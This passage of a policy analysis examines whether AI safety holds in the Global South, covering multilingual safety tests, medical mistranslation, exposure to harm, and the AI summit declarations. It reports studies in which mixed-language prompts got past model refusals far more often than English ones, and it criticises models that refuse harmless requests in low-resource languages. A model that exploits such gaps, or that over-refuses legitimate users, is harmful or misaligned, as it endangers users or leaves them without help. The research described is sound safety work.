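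Türkiye asked for something more formal than the statement Nkosi wanted. Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that a common international legal framework for AI was long overdue, and that he urged faster work on an international AI convention. Conventions normally bind the countries that ratify them, whereas Nkosi's statement would mostly apply political pressure.

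Türkiye is an imperfect example of Southern opinion because it belongs to NATO and the OECD. Neither call commits its government to the narrow meaning of safety, since a framework or convention could cover surveillance as well as loss of control. But Nkosi's concern about uncontrolled models is close to the central focus of the frontier safety agenda, and he raised it on behalf of a government that also wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

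### Would a wider meaning weaken work on catastrophe?

People who defend the narrow meaning of safety worry that a broader one could draw resources away from catastrophic risk without anyone deciding to neglect it. For example, a government might add welfare and lending software to the duties of a safety institute whose 40 staff all test frontier models, but give it no more money. The institute might then receive 500 letters a month from people who were refused loans and none from people who were spared a pandemic. After three years, 30 of the staff could be working on loans and welfare because each small transfer looked reasonable at the time.

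A broad definition of AI safety also makes it easier for governments to claim success. A government could tighten its lending rules, announce progress on AI safety and do nothing about biological weapons. Strong terms can also be applied too broadly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Wars and AI risks top UN General Assembly agenda* reports that, before the September debate, Secretary-General Guterres named uncontrolled AI development, climate change and widening inequality as existential threats. All three are serious, but calling them all existential does little to help an official who must choose between them.

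The opposing argument is that work on catastrophic risk needs the support of countries that care more about other harms. The campaign group Encode Justice (2025) argues that including the Global South makes international agreements more legitimate and stops companies from exploiting differences between countries' rules. If 30 countries require safety tests before a model's release and one with cheap electricity doesn't, a developer can move there. That country would give up investment by joining the agreement, and its government may want something in return.

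This is a good argument for including more countries, but those countries won't necessarily ask for a wider definition of safety. They might prefer computing power, money or early warning of dangerous flaws. Pakistan's foreign minister, for example, wanted assurance that a slowdown wouldn't shut his country out, which a wider definition alone wouldn't give him.

Ireri and colleagues offer a partial compromise. They ask developers to test frontier models under Southern conditions and to measure economic harm relative to the size of a country's economy, without adding every kind of AI harm to the list. The list would then include the blocked port in the $10 billion economy but not the refused grant.

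Governments could also broaden the term "AI safety" while protecting the specialists. "Public health" covers tobacco, dirty water and vaccination, but a laboratory that handles Ebola can still have its own staff and budget. Similarly, a government could call both pathogen tests and welfare audits "AI safety" and fund them separately. The broader term would dilute the specialists' work mainly if governments added new duties without new money.

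A country with only five AI specialists may not be able to fund both work on catastrophic risk and checks on the software its government uses. Its specialists probably can't get access to the internals of a Californian developer's model, but they could check the software its own welfare ministry is about to use. The argument that safety institutes should do what few others can supports frontier testing in London, but it may support checking welfare software in Lilongwe. Ireri and colleagues could reply that local specialists also know things about conflict and disease that frontier testers abroad don't, so the five might help most by spending part of their time on threat models.

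## Does safety tested in English hold in other languages?

Developers and safety institutes still do much of their testing in English. If a model that is safe in English isn't equally safe in Chichewa, passing those tests is weaker evidence of safety in Malawi than in Britain, even for risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. In that case, an AI safety specialist in Lilongwe has an important advantage over a frontier tester in London, because she probably speaks Chichewa.

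Most studies have found that models are less safe outside English, especially in low-resource languages. It is harder to say how bad the problem is now, because many of the studies tested models that developers have since replaced.

### Three ways to fail in another language

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* records an example of an AI system translating "waters have broken" as "thrown away water". A midwife who relied on that translation might not realise that a woman was about to give birth.

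A system can also comply with a harmful request that it would refuse in English, such as a request for help threatening a neighbour. Or it can misread a harmless request and refuse it, as when a farmer asks how to store pesticide safely and the system assumes he wants to poison someone.

A test that measures only one of these failures can mislead. A developer could get a perfect score for avoiding harmful answers in Chichewa by making the model refuse every request in that language, which would make it useless to Chichewa speakers. A model that is poor at Dinka, a language of South Sudan, may also seem safe because it answers a dangerous request with nonsense, which a tester would count as harmless. When a later version is better at Dinka, its answers become more useful to everyone, including people who make dangerous requests.

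### Why safety might not carry over

The simplest reason safety tested in English may not hold in other languages is a shortage of text. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) surveys research on a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and finds that most translation studies used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences. At 20 words a sentence, that is at most about 400,000 words, or four or five novels. Developers train English-speaking models on trillions of words.

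Safety training is also uneven. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples of good and bad answers. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) argue that this training still targets English and a few other well-supported languages, on the assumption that what the model learns will transfer to the rest. Some of it does, because a model links words for the same thing in different languages. But these links tend to be weaker in languages where the model has seen less text, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in English may not refuse it in Javanese.

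Many people also mix languages within a sentence, as Hindi and English speakers in India do every day. Testing a model separately in Hindi and English won't show how it handles a mix of the two.

Weak grading can hide safety gaps between languages. Human graders are expensive, so researchers often have another AI model mark the answers. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Telugu. If the grader catches every unsafe answer in English but only half of them in Telugu, it will report 10% for both languages.

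The tests themselves can also cost more. According to UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, using multilingual AI systems can cost up to five times as much as equivalent use in English. One reason is that companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models tend to split words in low-resource languages into more fragments.

The industry acknowledges the problem. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, reports that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and mixed-language prompts. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, which are central to the frontier safety agenda. People use the same model everywhere, so a safeguard that is weak in Swahili can also put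 people in Britain at risk.

### Unsafe answers in ten languages and in mixed sentences

Banerjee and colleagues bring together four studies from 2025. One used 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Open-source models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, gave far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. The study counted Bengali as low-resource, although it has more than 200 million speakers.

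Mixing languages had a larger effect. Harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when the wording mixed languages, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The weakness also appeared in mixed-language sentences that ordinary users had written. A fix the researchers tested recovered about 80% of the lost safety. Applied to the 60-point increase, that would lower the success rate to roughly 21%, still more than twice the English rate.

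Engineers can sometimes correct a single fact in a model without retraining it. Another of the studies found that corrections made this way in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If a developer fixed a wrong drug dose and checked the result only in English, a Kannada speaker could still get the wrong dose from the model.

The remaining study tested whether answers were culturally harmful, across 11 cultures and 11 areas of life such as religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models often passed standard checks for toxic language, yet people from the cultures concerned judged some of the same answers insensitive or harmful. These judgments are partly a matter of taste, but local knowledge also matters for detecting crime. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local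 languages. A safeguard that detects only fraud involving American banks and gift cards might miss it.

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee co-wrote both the synthesis and all four studies, so the synthesis isn't independent confirmation. The ten-language test covered open-source models, and companies that sell chatbots may add their own filters. The rise from 9% to 69% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the chatbots most people use in December 2026 may not show the same rise.

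### The safety institutes' joint tests

Government AI safety institutes ran a first joint test of a model in several languages in November 2024, according to a presentation by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. They gave Llama 3.1 405B school mathematics, reading comprehension and exam questions, and measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones. The exercise showed that such testing was feasible, but that the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

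Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise to find out whether and how test results change with the language used (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Kenya among the participants, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France and South Korea.

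The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. More than 6,000 translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards.

The clearest result, reported by the Frontier Model Forum, was that automatic grading differed materially from the judgement of human experts in several languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. A lack of training data could explain the gap in Telugu but not the one in Japanese, because there is an enormous amount of Japanese text online. Testers therefore can't assume that an automatic grader is reliable just because a language is well supported. Korea AISI's presentation adds that translations were imperfect and that grading was inherently subjective, which would affect human graders too.

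The exercise is less useful for comparing particular languages. If the institutes spread their 6,000 prompts evenly, they had a little over 100 for each type of harm in each language. With 120 prompts and a true failure rate of 10%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 5% and 15% by chance. Swahili was the only African language tested, and both models date from 2024, so the exercise is now useful mostly for showing how to test.

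### How antibiotics became insecticides

The best-known language failure in this debate is a medical mistranslation. The UN Panel wrote in its July 2026 report that machine translation into Tigrinya had turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement about intravenous insecticides. Orembo repeated the example and added that frontier tests rarely reveal such failures because testers seldom include the languages concerned. The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes another retelling from the news site Rest of World. None of these accounts identifies the system or dates the error, and the Panel's appears in a passage that opens with generative AI, so a reader could easily suppose that a current chatbot was responsible.

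The system was Google Translate, which Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues chose because earlier research suggested that physicians may use it to talk to patients. Their paper, *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), is the Panel's source. They presented it in November 2025, so the errors date from that year or earlier.

The team translated 1,000 English sentences, half into Amharic and half into Tigrinya. Some of the sentences came from World Health Organization documents, and the rest came from discharge notes that a Boston hospital gave to emergency patients. Two native speakers rated the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

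| English | Translated into | What the translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Tigrinya | Insecticide |
| Smallpox | Tigrinya | Syphilis |
| Gonorrhoea | Tigrinya | Diabetes |
| Seizure | Amharic | Erosion |
| Blood count | Amharic | Blood pressure |
| Gauze | Amharic | Gasoline |
| Wean down this medication | Amharic | Cut off breasts |

The insecticide error was consistent. One set of instructions told a patient he had received insecticide through a drip and was going home with more to take by mouth. Omissions could be as dangerous and harder to notice. An Amharic translation gave the dose and timing of amoxicillin but left out the drug's name. Another sentence dropped a "non-" and told a patient to put weight on an injured limb instead of keeping weight off it.

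Nigatu and colleagues found that in both languages over 17% of the mistranslations in patient instructions carried a high clinical risk. They had chosen sentences that would produce varied errors, partly by counting medical terms, so this isn't the rate patients would see in everyday use. The study doesn't report that anyone was hurt, since the team produced the translations for research.

Rephrasing the English first, or translating through a related language, didn't reduce the risk when the underlying translation was poor. Google may have fixed its translation of "antibiotic" since then, but that wouldn't show that it translates other hospital instructions safely.

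The same mistake could also cause a safety filter to block harmless requests. Banerjee and colleagues warn that translation errors can cause misjudgments when filters translate requests before checking them. If such a filter confused the Tigrinya words for antibiotics and insecticide, a mother who asked how many antibiotic tablets to give her child might appear to be asking about poison. There is much less evidence on how often this happens than on wrong or harmful answers.

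### The evidence behind the UN Panel's findings

The UN Panel reports that developers build and evaluate AI for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. It estimates that over 1,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion. For those languages, the main obstacle is that nobody has done the work of including them. Most of the other 6,000 have few speakers or little writing, so developers would have to collect text before they could include them.

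Counting languages exaggerates how many people automatic moderation leaves out. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) reports that moderation covers less than 1% of African languages, but a system that worked only in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and a few other large languages would cover far more than 1% of Africans. People who post only in a small language would still have little protection.

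The Panel also found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. It cites two papers for this. Wang and colleagues tested the safety of language models in 2024, so their results are now out of date. The other paper, the Google Translate study, is about wrong answers and doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The finding is probably right, but the studies that Banerjee and colleagues describe support it better than the papers the Panel cites.

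The Panel's statement that performance gaps between languages "are not narrowing" has weaker support. Two of the three works it cites are surveys of social and gender bias, and the third sets out research questions on AI for the Global South. None is an obvious source for a claim about performance trends.

The Panel returned to the subject in a November 2026 brief. It said that models "still perform far worse and can be less safe" in languages from Africa to the Caribbean, and recommended that countries test AI in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

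### Has the gap narrowed?

Some translation has become good enough to be useful. In 2021, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* found that 94% of translations were accurate in Spanish, but only 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. In a later hospital study, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, and did better than Google Translate in Albanian. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may well do better. But the two studies tested different languages, so they can't show how much translation into Farsi or Armenian has improved.

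Newer systems still make serious errors in low-resource languages. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), Google's Gemini translated from Dinka into English and turned "and with your history of diabetes" into "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" Osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, became "the bone of death". In Kanuri, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, a sentence about a ventilator ended up with the opposite meaning. Errors were even more frequent and severe in the languages where performance was lowest.

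The evidence on Tigrinya goes back further. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* (Abdelkadir, Abadi and Hadgu, 2023) tested Google, Microsoft and Lesan, a specialist translation service, on snippets from 806 articles. Mistranslation and omission were the most common problems, and both were still causing dangerous errors in the 2025 medical study. The two studies don't show whether the error rate rose or fell, because the earlier one used articles on subjects like politics and business.

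*MedErrBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to compare models' performance across languages. It tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in clinical notes. When the researchers translated their Chinese notes into English and Arabic, most models did worse in both, particularly in Arabic. Models are usually strong in English, so some of the drop probably came from the translation. The translated Arabic also lacked expressions and mistakes typical of notes originally written in Arabic. Multilingual safety tests that rely on translated prompts, as the institutes' joint exercise did, may have the same problems.

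Tech Policy Press's *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* argues that Western safety categories miss harms specific to African cultures. It cites a 2025 white paper that found most major models underperform in low-resource languages, but a single measurement can't show whether the gap is closing. ovr.news, which publishes AI-written summaries of research, describes a test of 15 models in which English-based checks overestimated safety in African languages. That is a reason to distrust English results, but it doesn't show a change over time either.

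Even repeated exercises may not be comparable. Singapore's government ran a multilingual challenge in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the latest edition drew over 80 participants from 14 countries, who looked for leaks of private data rather than stereotypes.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed for translation in languages with a fair amount of text. For refusing harmful requests in low-resource languages, none of these studies ran the same test on successive generations of models, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

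### Would better models close the gap unaided?

An optimist could say that this problem will go away as models improve, because they keep getting better at languages and much of what they learn in one transfers to others. ChatGPT-4, a general-purpose model, translated one hospital's discharge instructions into Albanian without a harmful error, and Albanian has roughly as many speakers as Tigrinya. Malawi might reasonably spend its money on nurses and wait for the next model.

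This is more plausible for wrong answers than for harmful ones, because knowing a language and knowing what to refuse in it are different skills. As with the hypothetical Dinka speaker's dangerous request, a model that gets better at a language can become more dangerous in it until its safety training catches up. Progress may also favour languages that are already ahead. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), from the AI company Cohere's research lab, describes a growing gap. For example, developers increasingly use models to write and filter training data, which works best in languages the models already handle well.

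Waiting also saves less than it seems to, because targeted work can take few resources. In the ten-language study, researchers improved safety in every language by adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while preserving its general abilities. The UN Panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned.

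A good test would define success in advance. Suppose the rate of harmful answers falls from 4% to 1% in English and from 20% to 8% in Swahili. The gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to 7, but the Swahili rate goes from five times the English rate to eight times. People could cite the same results to argue that the disparity had narrowed or that it had widened. It would be better to choose a limit, such as 5%, and see when each language gets below it.

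To test whether safety holds across languages, native speakers should write requests themselves in, for example, Chichewa, Tigrinya, Bengali and mixed Hindi and English, with a matching set in English. Each set would include factual questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that a model couldn't pass by refusing everything. Other speakers of each language would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. About 430 requests of each type in each language would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% failure rate and a 10% one.

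Researchers would have to repeat this on several successive models from the same developer, which would have to disclose the languages included in its safety training. If Chichewa falls below the limit without being included, the optimist is right and Malawi can wait. If only the included languages do, someone will have to write safety training material in Chichewa.

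## Are people in poorer countries more exposed to harm from AI?

When critics say that people in poorer countries are more exposed to harm from AI, they may mean that people there encounter more AI failures, that each failure hurts them more, or that fewer failures are recorded. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Even if a model makes more mistakes in Chichewa than in English, it doesn't necessarily harm more Malawians than Britons, because a smaller share of Malawians use AI.

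In the following invented example, countries A and B have the same population. Each error counts as a lasting harm unless somebody corrects it.

| | Country A | Country B | Country B with low adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI in a year | 10 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of errors put right | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Lasting harms | 10,000 | 70,000 | 7,000 |

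With 2 million uses, people in B encounter as many errors as people in A but suffer seven times as many lasting harms. With only 200,000 uses, they suffer fewer lasting harms than people in A, although B's software and complaints offices have not improved. Each use in B is still 35 times as likely to end in lasting harm as each use in A.

Low adoption can therefore keep total harm lower in a more vulnerable country, but perhaps not for long. Harm in B would exceed harm in A once B passed about 286,000 uses. If use in B doubled every year from 200,000 while use in A stayed the same, that would take about six months.

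Better software doesn't always reduce the total harm either. If B's error rate fell from 5% to 3% and people responded by using AI ten times as much, lasting harms would rise from 7,000 to 42,000. The extra use would also bring far more benefit, so this isn't a reason to avoid improving the software.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Its second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, with a world average of 18.8%, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

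Both sources describe the gap as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level, so Northerners remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI.

These averages hide large differences. In the first quarter, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States. IT-Online put South Africa's share at 23.1% and Japan's at 22.5%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which uses 2025 data, found rates below 10% in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. It also found that countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. People there may use AI less because it performs poorly in their languages, which would also reduce their exposure to its failures.

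The second-quarter averages also imply that the South has about four fifths of the world's working-age people and just over two thirds of its AI users. The South must include China to be that large. If every user experienced the same number of failures, most failures would happen in the South, even though the average person there would experience fewer than in the North.

All these figures are estimates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft starts from anonymised data on use of its own products and adjusts for how many people have computers and how many use phones instead. The adjustments matter most in countries where few people own a computer, which are often the poorest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

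A more serious limitation is that people don't have to use AI to be harmed by it. The Kenyan families whom a formula overcharged for health insurance, for example, would not count as users in Microsoft's measure. *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* (Bika, 2026) reports that about 2 billion people are still offline. They are safe from a chatbot's bad medical advice, but a ministry can still use software to refuse them a grant. Low adoption is good evidence about people's exposure to harm from using AI themselves, but almost none about their exposure to harm from institutions that use it.

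### Jobs at risk

Estimates of job losses generally put rich countries at greater risk. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), which summarises its latest World Development Report, puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The jobs most exposed are clerical and professional, and rich countries have more of them.

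The possible gains are more evenly spread. The World Bank expects AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in high-income ones. For every job at risk, developing economies have about 3.6 that could benefit, compared with about 1.3 in high-income economies.

But the losses may come first. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) describes a background study for the same report by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, covering 135 countries and about two thirds of the world's employment. According to the study, workers in developing countries whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so it can displace them quickly, while many of those it could help lack a reliable connection.

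In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers who match the World Bank's averages for developing economies, AI could automate 45 jobs and improve 162. If 40 of the 45 workers at risk are online but only 50 of the 162 who could gain are, the apparent advantage almost disappears.

Low- and middle-income countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk from AI than high-income countries. But they have roughly four times as many workers, so they probably have more jobs at risk in total.

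None of these figures counts people who have lost work. Such counts come mainly from rich countries, and their results differ. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Because the results from the United States and Denmark differ this much, neither is a good guide to what will happen in the Philippines.

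Job losses also fit awkwardly into a debate about AI failures, since they usually happen because a system works. But they can hurt people more in poorer countries. A Danish clerk who loses her job can usually claim unemployment benefit, while few workers in low-income countries can.

### Elections, deepfakes and fraud

The evidence on election interference is mostly individual cases, some much better documented than others. Segun and colleagues supply the three African cases below. The UN Panel describes the other two, though it doesn't name the United States.

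| Case | What people reported | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2024 | A self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election | Well for the attempt: OpenAI identified the accounts and banned them. Poorly for any effect on votes |
| Kenya, 2022 | Altered audio clips and bots spread false stories and worsened ethnic tension | Poorly: the source given is a BBC article about rumours over academic qualifications |
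| Ethiopia, 2020–2022 | Deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened conflict during the Tigray war | Poorly: the source given is an article about hate speech on Facebook and Telegram |
| United States, 2024 | Automated calls used a clone of the president's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary | Well: investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, and a regulator fined him |
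| Romania, 2024 | A platform appeared to favour one presidential candidate, and a court annulled the election | Partly: the annulment is certain, but the platform disputes its role |

The dates also weaken the Ethiopian claim. The war ended in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so easily produced AI-written propaganda can't have played much of a part. It is much more plausible that moderation software missed hate speech that people had written themselves, a failure Segun and colleagues list as a separate harm.

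The American case is well documented partly because American institutions had the staff and legal powers to investigate it. In Ghana, the evidence came from OpenAI, which made the tool. If the same group had run a model on its own computers, OpenAI would have had no evidence to find.

The Panel also cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024. That is about two per country in a year, which is surely far below the true number. For example, a fake recording in Hausa that spreads through private messages may never reach researchers who count deepfakes.

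The best evidence on fraud tends to concern large companies. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The firm confirmed the loss, and newspapers around the world covered it. A Ghanaian trader who sends $50 of mobile money to a scammer using a cloned voice may be hurt more by the loss than Arup was, but she is unlikely to report it even to the police.

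Police statistics rarely separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't, so no one can reliably say whether Ghanaians lose a larger share of their income to AI-enabled fraud than people in Hong Kong do.

### What the UN Panel's finding rests on

The UN Panel is more confident, saying in its July 2026 report that the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has limited local resilience and capacity to reduce them.

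For this claim, the report cites *SeeGULL Multilingual*, a 2024 dataset of stereotypes about people from different places. The dataset can help developers test whether a model repeats stereotypes in several languages, but it doesn't study misuse or compare how well countries recover from fraud or election interference. The citation may be in the wrong place, because the dataset fits much better with the report's preceding sentences, which are about AI's narrow coverage of languages and cultures.

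The Panel repeats the point in its security chapter, saying the South is "disproportionately exposed due to structural vulnerabilities". It lists reliance on foreign software, limited resilience, and data gaps that make systems work less well locally. This time it cites an article on "AI colonialism", a paper on AI's water footprint and an International Energy Agency report on critical minerals. These are relevant to the environmental costs the chapter also covers, but they are odd sources for a claim about misuse or faulty software.

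The two passages also seem to treat vulnerability and exposure as the same thing, although disaster researchers separate them. The Panel's reasons are mostly about vulnerability. A country with few AI users and weak institutions could be highly vulnerable but, for now, not very exposed.

The finding may still be right. Orembo plausibly argues that weak courts and understaffed regulators make harm last longer. Segun and colleagues make a similar but more careful claim, that the risks in Africa are "potentially more severe" even where fewer people use AI. They cite a paper by Abungu and colleagues, which is also mainly an argument about what could happen. Policymakers should therefore treat greater vulnerability as a reasonable hypothesis that the Panel has endorsed but not tested.

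### Harms that nobody records

The UN Panel points to two independent databases of AI incidents, one maintained by the OECD and the other by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but doesn't say how many of their entries come from the Global South. Without that figure and some idea of what the databases miss, readers can't use either one to rank countries by harm.

Databases of this kind depend heavily on news coverage, so a country with few technology reporters will seem safer than it is. In the earlier example of two invented countries, A has 10,000 lasting harms and B has 70,000. If journalists report 20% of the harms in A and 1% of those in B, a database will contain 2,000 incidents from A and 700 from B. A researcher who relied on the database would conclude that A is almost three times as dangerous as B, even though B has seven times as many harms.

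New laws may further distort the record of where AI harm occurs. The European Union will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems on its market, and California already has its own reporting rule. The number of incidents recorded in Europe could rise sharply even if the amount of harm there stays the same.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from their lists by comparing two of them. Suppose one list contains 100 incidents in a country, a second contains 80, and 20 appear on both. The second list includes a fifth of the incidents on the first, so if the lists are independent, it probably includes about a fifth of all incidents, which implies a total of around 400. If both lists draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method doesn't work for a country whose newspapers never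 cover AI.

Missing records also can't show that harm occurred. A short list of incidents in Malawi could mean that few happened or that many went unreported. Magaard found that outside audits are scarce, which makes underreporting more plausible.

Research on AI's economic effects has the same imbalance. The Panel reports that studies concentrate on the United States, Europe, English-language uses of AI, large firms and formal work. It warns that policies based on these studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. A street trader in Dakar has no employer to survey and no payroll record, so an economist could easily miss the time she saves by using AI or any customers she loses because of it.

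### What 69,290 papers show about research attention

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) shows how researchers can measure this kind of neglect, although it studies racial harm and not the Global South. It examines 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva, who works in Brazil, wrote it with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute in New York.

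They used a language model to read each title and abstract and sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second pass removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded what evidence each remaining paper used, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and whether it mentioned race.

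Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Under 1% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, so this research would rarely detect a problem with AI used in a clinic, whether in Nairobi or London.

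Part of the contrast comes from the definitions. Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, centred on misuse, misalignment and loss of control, and put most research on social bias in the ethics category. Silva acknowledges this and adds measures that don't depend on the category, such as the words used for the harm in each abstract. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety.

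The sorting seems fairly reliable. After weighting, a second language model agreed with the original on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research. One author reviewed 131 labels where the two models disagreed and sided with the original model on 73% of them. Nobody checked the papers where both models agreed, and an abstract can leave out a subject that the full paper discusses.

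Race is a poor substitute for geography, because a paper can be about how chatbots treat African American English without covering Ghana, or about crop advice for Ghanaian farmers without mentioning race. The study's closest figure is for papers whose main topic was "Global South and decolonial perspectives". There were 42, or 1% of the ethics papers and 0.06% of the whole collection.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list of safety topics had no such category and so no safety paper could have been counted there. A study of speech recognition in Swahili might well have been counted under unequal quality of service instead. Conference papers are also an incomplete guide to the field's priorities. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although these subjects dominate the frontier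 safety agenda. Much of the work on them appears in company reports and preprints, which Silva left out.

A researcher could adapt the method by having the model record which countries each study's participants, data or deployed system came from. Comparing the number of studies from each country with its population or number of AI users would measure the geographical gap directly.

### Which claims the data support

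The claim that people record fewer failures in poorer countries has the best support, though most of the evidence is indirect. There are very few published audits, and economic research concentrates on rich countries. A count of incidents in each country, with an estimate of how many go unreported, would be stronger evidence.

It is plausible that each failure hurts people more in poorer countries, and the Kenyan and Indian cases show how slowly a remedy can arrive. But remedies can be slow in rich countries too, as Australia's welfare scheme showed. These cases can't show that the harm is greater on average, and the sources the Panel cites don't show it either.

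Whether people in poorer countries encounter more AI failures depends on the type of AI and on whether one counts total failures or failures per person. Chatbots and similar products probably fail more often in total in poorer countries, because more of their users live there. The average person there may well encounter fewer failures, because lower use could outweigh the higher error rates in many languages. There isn't enough evidence to say who is more exposed to failures in software that governments and lenders apply to people who never chose it.

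People in the North are about 1.8 times as likely as people in the South to use the AI products Microsoft tracks. The average person in the South would therefore suffer as much harm from these products as the average person in the North if each Southern user suffered 1.8 times as much as each Northern user. That is much smaller than the 35-fold difference per use in the invented example. To find out whether the difference between real countries exceeds 1.8-fold, researchers would have to track the same kind of error in several of them, from the first mistake to its correction, and count the people for whom it was never corrected.

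## What the AI summits counted as safety, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have decided which harms matter without waiting for such research. They signed legally non-binding declarations on AI at four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and the focus changed slightly from one host to the next. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, six months later, co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with South Korea. France then held the AI Action Summit in Paris, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

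Across the summits, more countries signed and the word "safety" disappeared. The table uses a count by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India. Their figure of six for Paris seems to include the word "safe".

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed, besides the EU | 28 | 10 (leaders); 27 (ministers) | 58 | 87 on an early list |
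| African countries among them | 3 | 0; 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Latin American and Caribbean countries | 2 | 0; 2 | 4 | 10 |
| References to AI safety | 15 | 14 (leaders' text) | 6 | 0 |
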